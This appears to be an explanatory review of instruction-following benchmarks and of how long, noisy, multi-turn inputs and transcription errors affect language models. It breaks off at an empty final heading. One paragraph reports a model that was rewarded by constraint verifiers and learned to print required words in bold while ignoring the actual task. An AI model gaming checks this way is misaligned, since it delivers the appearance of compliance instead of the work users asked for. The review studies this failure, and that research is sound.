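# Testing whether language models follow instructions on long, noisy, multi-turn inputs

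## Academic instruction-following tests and how real requests differ

Instruction-following is the ability of a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give an answer that meets the user's request. Besides an answer on the right subject, a user may want only three sentences, a casual tone, a certain word left out, or the whole thing in German. Academic benchmarks, which are public tests with a fixed set of prompts, mostly measure this ability with short, clean requests whose requirements are easy to check. People at work also paste in an hour of automatic transcript or the text of a scanned contract, ask for something, and then change their minds about the format. It is not yet clear whether models that score well on the short requests also do well on the long, messy ones, and the answer depends on which features of the messy requests cause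 errors.

An instruction is anything the user tells the model to do. It normally contains a task, such as writing a recipe, and often some constraints. A constraint is a single requirement for the answer, such as a length limit, a format or a tone. The source text is the material the request is about, such as a transcript or a contract. Many academic prompts have no source text. A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer meets one constraint.

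### How IFEval works

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human rating is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. A second language model can judge answers quickly, but its mistakes affect the scores. Requests such as "write with a funny tone" also have no exact standard for passing. So they included only constraints that a short program can check with the same result every time.

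The test uses 25 types of instruction in nine groups. A prompt can require certain keywords, forbid others, or fix how often a word or letter appears. It can set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. It can also call for a title in double angle brackets, an exact number of bullet points, capital letters throughout, no commas, or a given closing phrase. Most types have slots to fill, so "at least {N} words" becomes a different constraint with each number.

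Adding constraints to a task at random soon produces illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. To build their set of 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt, then used a language model to identify the illogical combinations and to rephrase the remaining prompts so that no single wording dominated. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand. In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in eleven words, and passes. An answer naming the wrong builder would also pass, because the verifier only counts words.

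Exact matching can also reject answers that any reader would accept. If the prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the match fails because the raw text contains asterisks. IFEval therefore has two checks. The strict check runs the verifier on the answer as it stands. The loose check runs it on eight versions of the answer and passes if any version does. These versions cover every combination of three edits, including no edits. The edits delete the asterisks that mark bold and italic type, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), and the last line (often "Hope it helps.").

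Scoring a short answer by hand shows the difference. Suppose a prompt asks for a lunch invitation of at most 17 words that includes the keyword "lunch" and ends with the cake sentence. The model's answer has three lines. The first is "Sure, here it is:", the second is "Lunch on Friday at noon? Come to the canteen.", and the third is the cake sentence with its last five words in bold.

| Constraint | Strict check | Loose check |
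|---|---|---|
| At most 17 words | Fail: 19 words | Pass: 15 words without the first line |
| Contains "lunch" | Pass | Pass |
| Ends with the cake sentence | Fail: asterisks break the match | Pass: match succeeds without asterisks |

The loose check gives the correct result for the cake constraint but not for the length constraint, since the user received 19 words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of false pass and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. The loose check also tests each constraint separately, so it can in principle pass an answer even if no single version of the answer meets them all.

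Two scores summarise such verdicts. The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every constraint. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all constraints that the answers meet, counted one by one. Write $v_{ij} = 1$ if the answer to task $i$ meets constraint $j$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ tasks and $k_i$ constraints in task $i$:

$$\text{task-level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} v_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{constraint-level} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}}{\sum_{i} k_i}$$

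*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these names; the IFEval paper calls the same quantities "prompt-level" and "instruction-level" accuracy. Under the strict check, the lunch invitation meets one of its three constraints, so it fails as a task. If the model also met both constraints of a second task, its task-level rate would be 50% and its constraint-level rate 60%. The gap between the two rates usually grows with the number of constraints per task. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 73% of tasks with three constraints.

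IFEval produces four scores because it has two checks, strict and loose, and two ways of counting, by task and by constraint. For GPT-4 in late 2023, Zhou and colleagues measured 76.9% at task level and 83.6% at constraint level with the strict check, and 79.3% and 85.4% with the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model of the time, scored between 43.1% and 59.1%. An unspecified "IFEval score" could be any of the four or an average of them. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four, which would be 81.3% for GPT-4, while *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of nine language models, reports only strict results. A gap of a few points between two published scores may therefore come from how they were calculated rather than from the models.

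### IFBench and the scores today

One weakness of a test with 25 known constraint types is that developers can train models for those types, and they do. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many developers generate training data for following constraints, and that the technical report on one model, Nemotron-4, describes combining made-up instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. They built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types, to test how well models follow constraints outside that list.

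They collected the new types from people who use language models and wrote others themselves to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, then kept those they could write a Python verifier for. The types fall into seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy. For example, one type requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The tasks come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so no model could have trained on them. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its task. The set has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each and uses the same strict and loose checks as IFEval. In a second version of the test, the model is given a task and an answer to it, and must rewrite the answer to meet the constraint.

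In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while models with as few as two billion parameters could score above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they have learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. The gap alone does not prove this, because the team deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench. Its two-to-one ratio of statements to questions would be harder than IFEval's ban on commas even for a model that had seen neither. The team found better evidence by training a model on IFEval's constraint types with different numbers, for example sentence limits between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the same constraint types with the test's range, so the difference must lie in the numbers.

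Training against verifiers can also lower the general quality of a model's answers. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model each time a verifier passed its answer, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The worst outputs ignored the task. One prompt combined a problem about the best price for potted flowers with a minimum length, some highlighting and a few required words, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeatedly printed the required words in bold and did not address the pricing problem. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem contrived because they used only ones that a program can check.

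IFEval is now close to its ceiling. The best models' strict task-level rate rose from 76.9% in 2023, scored by GPT-4, to between 80% and 82% a year later in *Eureka*, when some groups of constraints were already near 100%. In November 2026, LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects developers' own figures, listed 96.5% on the same measure for Sarvam.ai's Sarvam-105B-1711. It also listed 96.7% for LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone, without specifying which variant of the score this was. Because such a small model scores near the top, IFEval can no longer be used to determine which large model follows instructions best.

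It is less clear whether IFBench has saturated. On 11 May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the institute where much of the IFBench team works, published an interview with Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Jackson said that most tests in the company's combined index saturate within about six months but that IFBench had lasted longer. Five weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", saying it no longer separated the leading models well enough. Yet the scores in May ranged widely, from 82.9% for Grok 4.20 down to between 54% and 59% for the leading Claude models, some of which ranked near the top of the overall index.

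The best score has hardly moved since. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page had Grok 4.3 in first place with 83.3%. About one attempt in six still fails, so there is room for scores to rise. The plateau may come from faulty or near-impossible prompts, or from constraints that developers see no reason to train for, and the published scores are not enough to tell which. Artificial Analysis still runs 294 of the prompts, five times per model, outside the index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) instead added two quite different tests to the index. One is GDP.pdf, whose tasks draw on 4,592 pages of PDF documents, and the other is a test of office work whose files include Slack exports and interview transcripts.

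### What customers asked for in 2022

The complaint that public tests do not resemble real use is older than both benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which was built to continue text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on example answers written by people and then on people's rankings of its outputs. Most of the prompts came from customers, so OpenAI could compare what customers wanted with what researchers were testing.

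Hired labelers sorted the customers' prompts by use. Open-ended generation, such as writing a story, made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, together about 57%. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in academic datasets, made up about 18%. Summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text, the uses that most clearly involve source text, made up less than 9% in total.

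Ouyang and colleagues then trained two more copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are collections of public language-processing datasets recast as instructions. Each copy was trained on about a million examples. On customers' prompts, the labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%. The researchers give two reasons: academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, and their inputs are less varied than what people actually type.

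InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on prompts from the same source and on rankings from the same team of labelers. A fairer comparison is with the intermediate model, which was trained only on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, without rankings. Against that model, the FLAN version still won only 30% of comparisons and the T0 version 27%. The labelers' tastes may have helped the intermediate model too, since they wrote most of its examples. Even so, training on 13,000 prompts closer to real requests worked better than training on a million academic ones, which is hard to explain by the labelers' tastes alone.

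The 2022 data are now dated, and even then they covered only part of real use. Ouyang and colleagues took the prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and left out everything that customers sent from working products. The prompts were also short, with a median of 49 tokens (words or parts of words) in the test set and a maximum of 2,048 across all the datasets. Just over a quarter of the prompts in the ranking data included an explicit constraint. One illustrative request does resemble current ones, as it supplies a chat between a customer and a service agent and asks for a summary that states any complaints. But the comparison with FLAN and T0 concerned kinds of task, not long inputs, damaged inputs or rules that change.

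### A meeting transcript and three requests

In a hypothetical example, four people meet for 40 minutes to plan a clinic's move to a new building. Software transcribes the recording and exports it as a PDF. Ruth, who took part, copies the text into a chat assistant and asks for the action items in at most ten bullets, each with an owner and a deadline. After getting the list, she asks for no more than six bullets, with deadlines written as day and month. In a third message, she says the list is going to the landlord and asks the assistant to remove the owners' names.

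An IFEval-style verifier could count the bullets, but it would also pass ten bullets of invented tasks. All the other possible failures come from the input, which differs from an academic prompt in five ways.

The most obvious difference is length. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the transcript is about 6,000 words or 8,000 tokens, roughly four times the longest prompt in the InstructGPT data. The action items are scattered through it. In minute 3 someone agrees to book the removal van, and in minute 37 someone else cancels it. Between the two are ten minutes about parking, and passages like this, which are correctly transcribed but irrelevant to the list, are called distractors.

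Transcription errors change the words themselves. For example, the software might write "the thirtieth" when the speaker said "the thirteenth", and "case" when the speaker said "Kees", a colleague's name. A careful model may recover the name from other lines where it appears correctly, but it is unlikely to recover the date, because both dates are plausible. If it copies "the thirtieth" into the list, it has done what Ruth asked given the text it received, but she will still miss the deadline.

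Copying text can scramble its layout even when every word is right. The PDF has speakers' names in the left column and their speech in the right. Copying can put all the names on a page first and all the speech after them, with "Page 7 of 19" in the middle of a sentence. Nobody can then tell who said "I'll do that by Friday", which matters because Ruth asked for owners.

The transcript also contains sentences phrased as instructions. For example, a colleague tells Ruth, "Forget the bullets, just write it up as one paragraph." The model should not obey this, because it is part of the source text. Some of these sentences still contain information the model needs. When the chair says "take the fire inspection off the list", the model has to use that remark to decide whether the fire inspection belongs among the action items, even though the chair isn't addressing the model.

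The last difference is that Ruth's request spans several turns. By the third message, she has cut the limit from ten bullets to six, added a date format, and dropped the rule about owners. The six-bullet limit and the date format are standing instructions, which apply to later answers until Ruth changes them, even though the third message mentions neither. The conversation also still contains the model's first list, including any mistakes in it.

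Misheard words, scrambled columns and stray footers are all noise, meaning errors and clutter that the user did not intend. In the examples so far, the noise is in the source text, but it can also be in the instruction. Ruth might type "at most tne bullets", or dictate the request and have the software write "at most then bullets". The transcript may be perfect, but the constraint is garbled, and the model has to work out what Ruth meant. Ouyang and colleagues set a fairly clear standard for this when they told their labelers that a helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly.

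No equally simple standard exists for noise in the source text. Changing "tne" to "ten" repairs a typing slip, but changing "thirtieth" to "thirteenth" alters a fact on a guess, and Ruth would probably rather have a note that the date looks doubtful. Noise in the instructions and noise in the source text also need separate experiments. IFEval++, a variant of IFEval that Xu and colleagues mention, alters the wording of the prompts, and models lose accuracy to different degrees as a result. To measure the effect of a bad transcript instead, an experimenter has to leave the request untouched, damage only the transcript, and compare the answers with those for a clean one.

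## What long inputs do to instruction-following

Length is the easiest of these differences to study because an experimenter can add text to a prompt without changing the rest. Added length can make a model fail at any of three steps in Ruth's first request: finding the remark about booking the van, inferring that the later cancellation takes the van off the list, and keeping to the limit of ten bullets. A model that succeeds at one step can still fail at the next. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a study of long dialogues, scores recall and compliance separately because a model can restate a constraint correctly and still break it.

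### Needle tests and RULER

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides one sentence in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks the model for it. The question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, and the answer is copied from it, so the test measures little besides retrieval. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, goes somewhat further. Its 13 tasks cover retrieval, tracing a chain of references, aggregation and question answering, according to Mai and Attia in *HELM Long Context*. In the question-answering tasks, a longer input means more distractor passages around the ones that hold the answer. The scoring looks for the right string in the output and does not check the form of the answer.

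*Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that when RULER appeared, almost all of the 17 models it tested found a single needle flawlessly, but only half performed satisfactorily on the full set of tasks at 32,000 tokens. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports the same pattern in 18 later models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, which had near-perfect needle scores but became less reliable on other simple tasks as the input grew.

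By May 2026, Su, Fang and colleagues (*ACC*, 2026) considered needle tests and RULER largely saturated. They name two harder tests, GraphWalks and MRCR, as the new standard for model releases. In GraphWalks, the model must follow links through a long description of a network. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several identical requests, such as "write a poem about tapirs", and the model must return the second or third poem. With two such requests, GPT-5.1 scored 73.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 81.6; with four, they scored 47.9 and 60.3. MRCR also includes a small instruction to begin the reply with a given code, and a reply without the code scores zero. A low score can therefore come from a model that found the right poem but left out the code.

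Newer models find plainly named facts in much longer inputs. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures and questioned five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about it. Recall stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. None of the models invented a missing fact in 5,760 attempts to elicit one, but near their limits they often refused to answer.

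Performance starts to drop at shorter input lengths when the model has to infer something. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on BABILong, which requires reasoning over facts buried in other text, and on NoLiMa, where the question shares few words with the passage that answers it. Accuracy on both tests fell between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Not every model and task shows this early drop. On LongCodeEdit, a coding test from the blogger nrehiew's *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed stable up to the test's maximum of 128,000 tokens, while Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 failed before 32,000.

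### LIFBench

*LIFBENCH* (2024) adds the third ability, obeying. Each prompt consists of a short description of the situation, a long source text and, at the very end, an instruction. The source text comes from one of three scenarios, with eleven tasks between them:

- List: a numbered list of random identifiers and short sentences. The model might have to return the eighth entry, or any entry from a certain part of the list.
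- MultiDoc: a collection of documents of 300 to 500 tokens each. The model finds duplicates or labels every document by a given rule.
- OneDoc: a chain of essays in which some sentences carry a tag. The model repeats or extracts tagged sentences, or decides whether a given sentence has the tag, sometimes with "apple" for yes and "banana" for no.

The researchers created 2,766 prompts by varying each task's input length, instruction wording, and details such as the position number or the required answer words. They added list entries or documents to reach six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. To make the final wordings as different as possible, they had GPT-4 and Claude produce more than 40 rewrites of each instruction, grouped similar rewrites by computer, and took one from the centre of each group.

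A program scores the answers by points. If point $s$ on task $t$ is worth up to $\tilde{s}$ and the model's answers earn $f_s$ on average, the task score is

$$\text{ARS}_t = \frac{\sum_s f_s}{\sum_s \tilde{s}}$$

For the instruction "return the eighth entry", a response gets one point for the correct format, two for copying something from the list, and one for choosing the right entry. A correctly formatted copy of the wrong entry therefore gets three of the four points, or 0.75, so these scores are not comparable with IFEval's pass rates.

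Stability has its own measure. The program computes a separate score for each length, giving a set $\mathcal{Y}$, and divides the standard deviation of these scores by their mean:

$$\text{IFS} = \frac{\sigma(\mathcal{Y})}{\overline{\mathcal{Y}}}$$

IFS measures how much a model's scores vary, relative to their average, across input lengths, wordings and changed details. Lower values mean steadier performance. For example, if one model scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 at three lengths and another scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, both have a standard deviation of 0.08, but the first has an IFS of 0.12 and the second 0.27 because its average is lower. IFS doesn't show whether scores rise or fall, and a model that scored 0.2 at every length would have a perfect IFS of zero, so it is only meaningful alongside the scores themselves.

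GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the 20 models, at 0.758, and was the steadiest across lengths, with an IFS of 0.086. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.694 but was less steady, with a length IFS of 0.263. Most of these 2024 models declined markedly beyond 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Points for picking out the right item fell most, while points for format stayed nearly level up to 128,000 tokens in most models. The formatting instruction was the last thing in the prompt, so this difference may not hold when it appears earlier.

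### VerIFY

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions given at the start of a conversation. In its benchmark, VerIFY, the first message contains a standing instruction, such as "Respond in two sentences" or a ban on the letter "q". Prewritten exchanges on other subjects follow, and the model writes only the last reply, which a verifier checks. Each of the 28 instructions has ten final questions. Five are ordinary, and five invite an answer that would break the instruction, such as asking for the colour of grass after a ban on the word "green".

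The team prepared the earlier replies in three versions: unaltered, edited so that all obey the instruction, and edited so that all break it. The table shows the share of final replies that complied when the filler was question-and-answer exchanges.

| Model | Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Unaltered | 62.5% | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| | All obey | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
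| | All break | 58.9% | 31.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Unaltered | 70.0% | 66.1% | 56.1% |
| | All obey | 77.1% | 68.2% | 63.6% |
| | All break | 54.6% | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Most replies avoid the letter "q" even without being told to, so these rates need to be compared with a baseline. With unaltered filler and no instruction, about 35% of replies complied. The smallest model, Gemma 7B, averaged 37.4% with the instruction, so the instruction had almost no effect on it.

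Fifty turns of these conversations come to fewer than 5,000 tokens, which is less than Ruth's transcript and well within what these models can read. But each turn adds another example of the model's supposed earlier behaviour, and the model tends to copy these examples. When all the earlier replies broke the rule, Llama 3 70B's compliance fell from 75.7% at ten turns to 31.4% at fifty, even though every user message, including the last, repeated the instruction. When the earlier replies followed the rule and every message repeated it, Llama 3 8B's compliance fell only from 86.4% to 83.9%. In *SEQUOR* (2026), too, most models fell below 60% by turn 50, although every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

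Robinette and colleagues then tested six strategies for recovering from a mistake. They took conversations in which the replies followed the instructions, inserted one reply that didn't five turns before the end, and let the model write the remaining replies. Each time a verifier detected a failure, they applied one of the strategies. The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points, averaged over the three conversation lengths.

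| Strategy | What follows a failed reply | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compliance rate) | | 56.7% | 46.4% | 61.7% | 80.0% |
| Reinstruct | The next message repeats the instruction | +6.7 | +31.2 | +3.7 | +4.3 |
| Teach | It also explains the mistake | +6.4 | +30.6 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
| Rewrite | A model corrects the bad reply in the history | +6.9 | +6.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
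| Combine | The next message explains, shows a corrected reply and repeats the instruction | −3.0 | +27.0 | +0.1 | +4.8 |
| Summarize | A summary replaces the conversation, and the instruction follows it | +4.3 | +33.0 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Instruction Guided Attention | (changes the model itself) | −15.7 | +36.7 | not reported | not reported |

Instruction Guided Attention changes how the model weighs its input. Attention determines how much each earlier token counts when a language model produces the next one, and the weights add up to one. The method computes attention to the instruction and to everything else separately, then mixes the two results 60 to 40, so the instruction's share no longer shrinks as the conversation grows. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" comes from this method on Gemma 2 27B and is a relative gain, from 46.4% to 83.1%. On Gemma 7B, the same method often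 led to evasive replies.

Gemma 2 27B had unusually large room for improvement because one planted mistake had lowered its compliance to about a third in the longer conversations. For the other three models, the best strategy added between four and seven points. Simply repeating the instruction helped all four models and added only about 30 tokens. Longer corrections can reduce compliance. Robinette and colleagues attribute Combine's loss on Gemma 7B to instructions that forbid certain words, because the correction repeats those words.

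### Where the instruction stands

A reminder also moves the instruction closer to the reply, and distance is one of the proposed causes of failure. *MGAL* (2026) tested the effect of distance by having models choose sentences to fill gaps in a long document. Whether the instruction was at the beginning, middle or end, accuracy rose for gaps near it and fell for gaps far from it.

Earlier research found that models recall facts best from the beginning and end of the input and worst from the middle, a U-shaped curve. It is doubtful whether this holds for instructions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that most of this research used questions that required retrieving a single passage, whereas a standing rule applies all the time. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied systems that condense a long conversation before continuing it, and found that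 side constraints survived more often the later the user had stated them. Unlike in the U-shaped curve, constraints from the middle survived more often than those from the top.

Studies disagree on whether the order of constraints in a list affects compliance. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between position and compliance in lists of up to ten instructions, and models generally followed those in the middle as well as the first or last. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models complied more with later constraints, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did not. Neither the system prompt, where a developer sets rules in advance, nor the user's message is generally the better place for instructions. When Eliav gave five models 160 rules at once, two did better with the rules in the system prompt, two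 did better with them in the user's message, and placement made no difference to one.

The content of an instruction may matter more than its position. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed identical instructions in four positions, and compliance ranged from 26% when the instruction was in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated it. But differences between the instructions explained four times as much of the variation as position did. The safest approach for Ruth is to put the request after the transcript and repeat any rule that matters, without worrying about which rule comes first.

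### Distractors and rival statements

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to eleven existing tests and gave them to seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The material was a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chat histories and 48.0 with look-alike passages. The average for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 72.0 to 61.1, 54.9 and 50.2, respectively.

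The worst reported loss, 80.6% for a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, somewhat exaggerates the effect. Lee and colleagues average scores with the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Losses also varied by task and model. Look-alike passages cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where the answer must come from supplied documents, but by fewer than five points on competition mathematics. On MultihopRAG, gpt-oss-120b also lost fewer than five points.

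When the input contained distractors, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning grew longer. The models may have built on the irrelevant text, but hard questions also tend to produce long reasoning. A prompt meant to make Qwen3-4B more robust lowered its average score from 35.7 to 34.8 with random documents and from 34.8 to 32.6 with random chats, and raised it from 24.6 to 25.0 with look-alike passages. Training that rewarded the model for identifying useful information raised its average with random documents from 35.7 to 55.5.

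Distractors make the input both longer and more confusing. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated these effects by holding the length fixed and changing only the filler. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. It fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above when the filler was similar statements about the codes of other things, and sometimes of the river itself.

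Almost all of this loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such a conflicting statement, accuracy across five small models was at least 97%, even when the input contained many statements of the same form. With a conflicting statement, accuracy was between 25% and 52%, but nothing in the input marked one code as the true one, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The experiment shows that filler has little effect on finding a fact when it doesn't conflict with that fact, but it is weaker evidence of how well models ignore material that is merely similar.

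A better way to test interference is to ask the model for the latest value of something that has changed several times, because that question has a right answer. *Instruction Capacity* reports such a test, in which accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew. With the length held fixed, accuracy also fell as the number of tracked items grew. Llama 4 Maverick went from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. Meetings are full of such updates, and three successive dates for the same delivery probably do more harm to Ruth's list than ten minutes of talk about parking.

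### Length alone

Researchers still disagree about whether length does harm by itself, with no distraction and nothing to search for. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests this by taking short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserting filler between the information and the question. The researchers also had two open models recite the original problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

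Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. In one example, a model's answer correctly restated that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, then concluded that x2 was unknown. To rule out the information's position as the cause, Du and colleagues moved it directly in front of the question and put the spaces before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B. They then blocked all attention to the filler but left the other tokens' position numbers unchanged. With 30,000 tokens hidden, Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell from 62.8% to 41.7%.

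Larger models did much better with blank filler. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost no accuracy when adding up three variables. On school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, Gemini gained 6.2 points and GPT-4o lost 7. GPT-4o also lost 1 point on general knowledge. A Claude model's general knowledge score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so many of its replies were probably refusals or unusable rather than wrong choices.

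Liu objects that hiding the filler leaves a kind of gap in the token numbering that never occurs in training, and that this gap may itself lower accuracy. In the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about half the answers right with the filler hidden and at least 96% with the same filler visible. Blank spaces are not a neutral control either. At 4,096 tokens on the general-knowledge questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with ordinary neutral text, 53.9% with that text hidden and 36.0% with spaces.

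This weakens the case that length alone is harmful but does not settle the question, because Liu did not test visible neutral text on the knowledge questions beyond 4,096 tokens. Both sets of experiments leave out the leading models of 2026, and both score whether an answer is right, not whether it meets a limit on bullets or words. The level format score in *LIFBENCH* is still the evidence closest to Ruth's request.

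Shortening the input can improve accuracy. Du and colleagues had models first copy out the relevant passage, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only that passage and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on RULER's questions. But the method depends on finding the right passage, and the open models failed at this often enough on RULER that the method lowered their scores.

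## Errors and self-corrections in speech transcripts

Copying out the relevant passage helps only if what it says is right. Some words in Ruth's transcript are transcription errors, and others are accurate but no longer apply because the speaker took them back a second later. Speech researchers have studied both problems and usually measure transcript quality by a single number, the word error rate.

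### Word error rate

The word error rate (WER) compares an automatic transcript with a person's correct one. A program lines up the two texts and counts the words that differ ($S$, substitutions), the words missing from the automatic transcript ($D$, deletions) and the extra words in it ($I$, insertions). It divides the total by $N$, the number of words actually spoken:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

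*Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) gives an example in which a recogniser turns "The train from Boston is leaving on time" into "The train to Austin is leading again".

| Spoken | The | train | from | Boston | is | leaving | on | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed | The | train | to | Austin | is | leading | again | |
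| Error | | | S | S | | S | S | D |

Four substitutions and one deletion against an eight-word reference transcript give a word error rate (WER) of 5/8, or 62.5%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. *PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested audio models on Persian transcription, and two small Gemma models averaged 586% and 889%, mostly because they sometimes repeated the same clause until they reached the length limit.

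Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I was at home". The transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" each contain one error in four words, so both have a WER of 25%, but only the second reverses the meaning. In Ruth's 6,000-word transcript, the misheard deadline adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the WER.

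Harrington and colleagues studied how often transcription errors change the meaning, using five-minute recordings of 13 young British men with regional accents. About 10% of the transcribed content was wrong, and 59% of the errors were substitutions. The researchers judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning, but this includes minor changes such as "don't know" for "didn't know". About half made no sense in context, so a careful reader could notice them. But 26.5% of the substitutions made sense, sounded like the original and meant something else, such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that".

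Even people with access to the recording miss many such errors. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected misheard place names and pronouns. The transcription software also once left out eleven seconds of speech, and it produced words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. These were recordings of one speaker at a time in a quiet room, with a microphone around the neck. The software would probably make more errors on a meeting of four people who interrupt each other.

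Two speech recognisers with the same word error rate (WER) can produce transcripts that are not equally useful. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compared two recognisers on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as email addresses, dates and amounts. Both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper large-v3 preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 preserved 78.8%.

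An alternative is to measure how often a model's answers change when it is given an automatic transcript instead of a correct one. In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025) had one language model write questions about a correct transcript and a second answer them twice, once from each transcript. A third model compared the answers, and the answer error rate is the share of questions whose answers differed. On recordings of political speeches, the best recogniser had a WER of 17.8% and the worst 44.1%, but their answer error rates were 43.7% and 47.2%. On read audiobooks, about a quarter of the answers differed even at a WER below 3%. Some of these differences may not come from transcription, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts and the experiment did not control for this.

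### How much noise a summary tolerates

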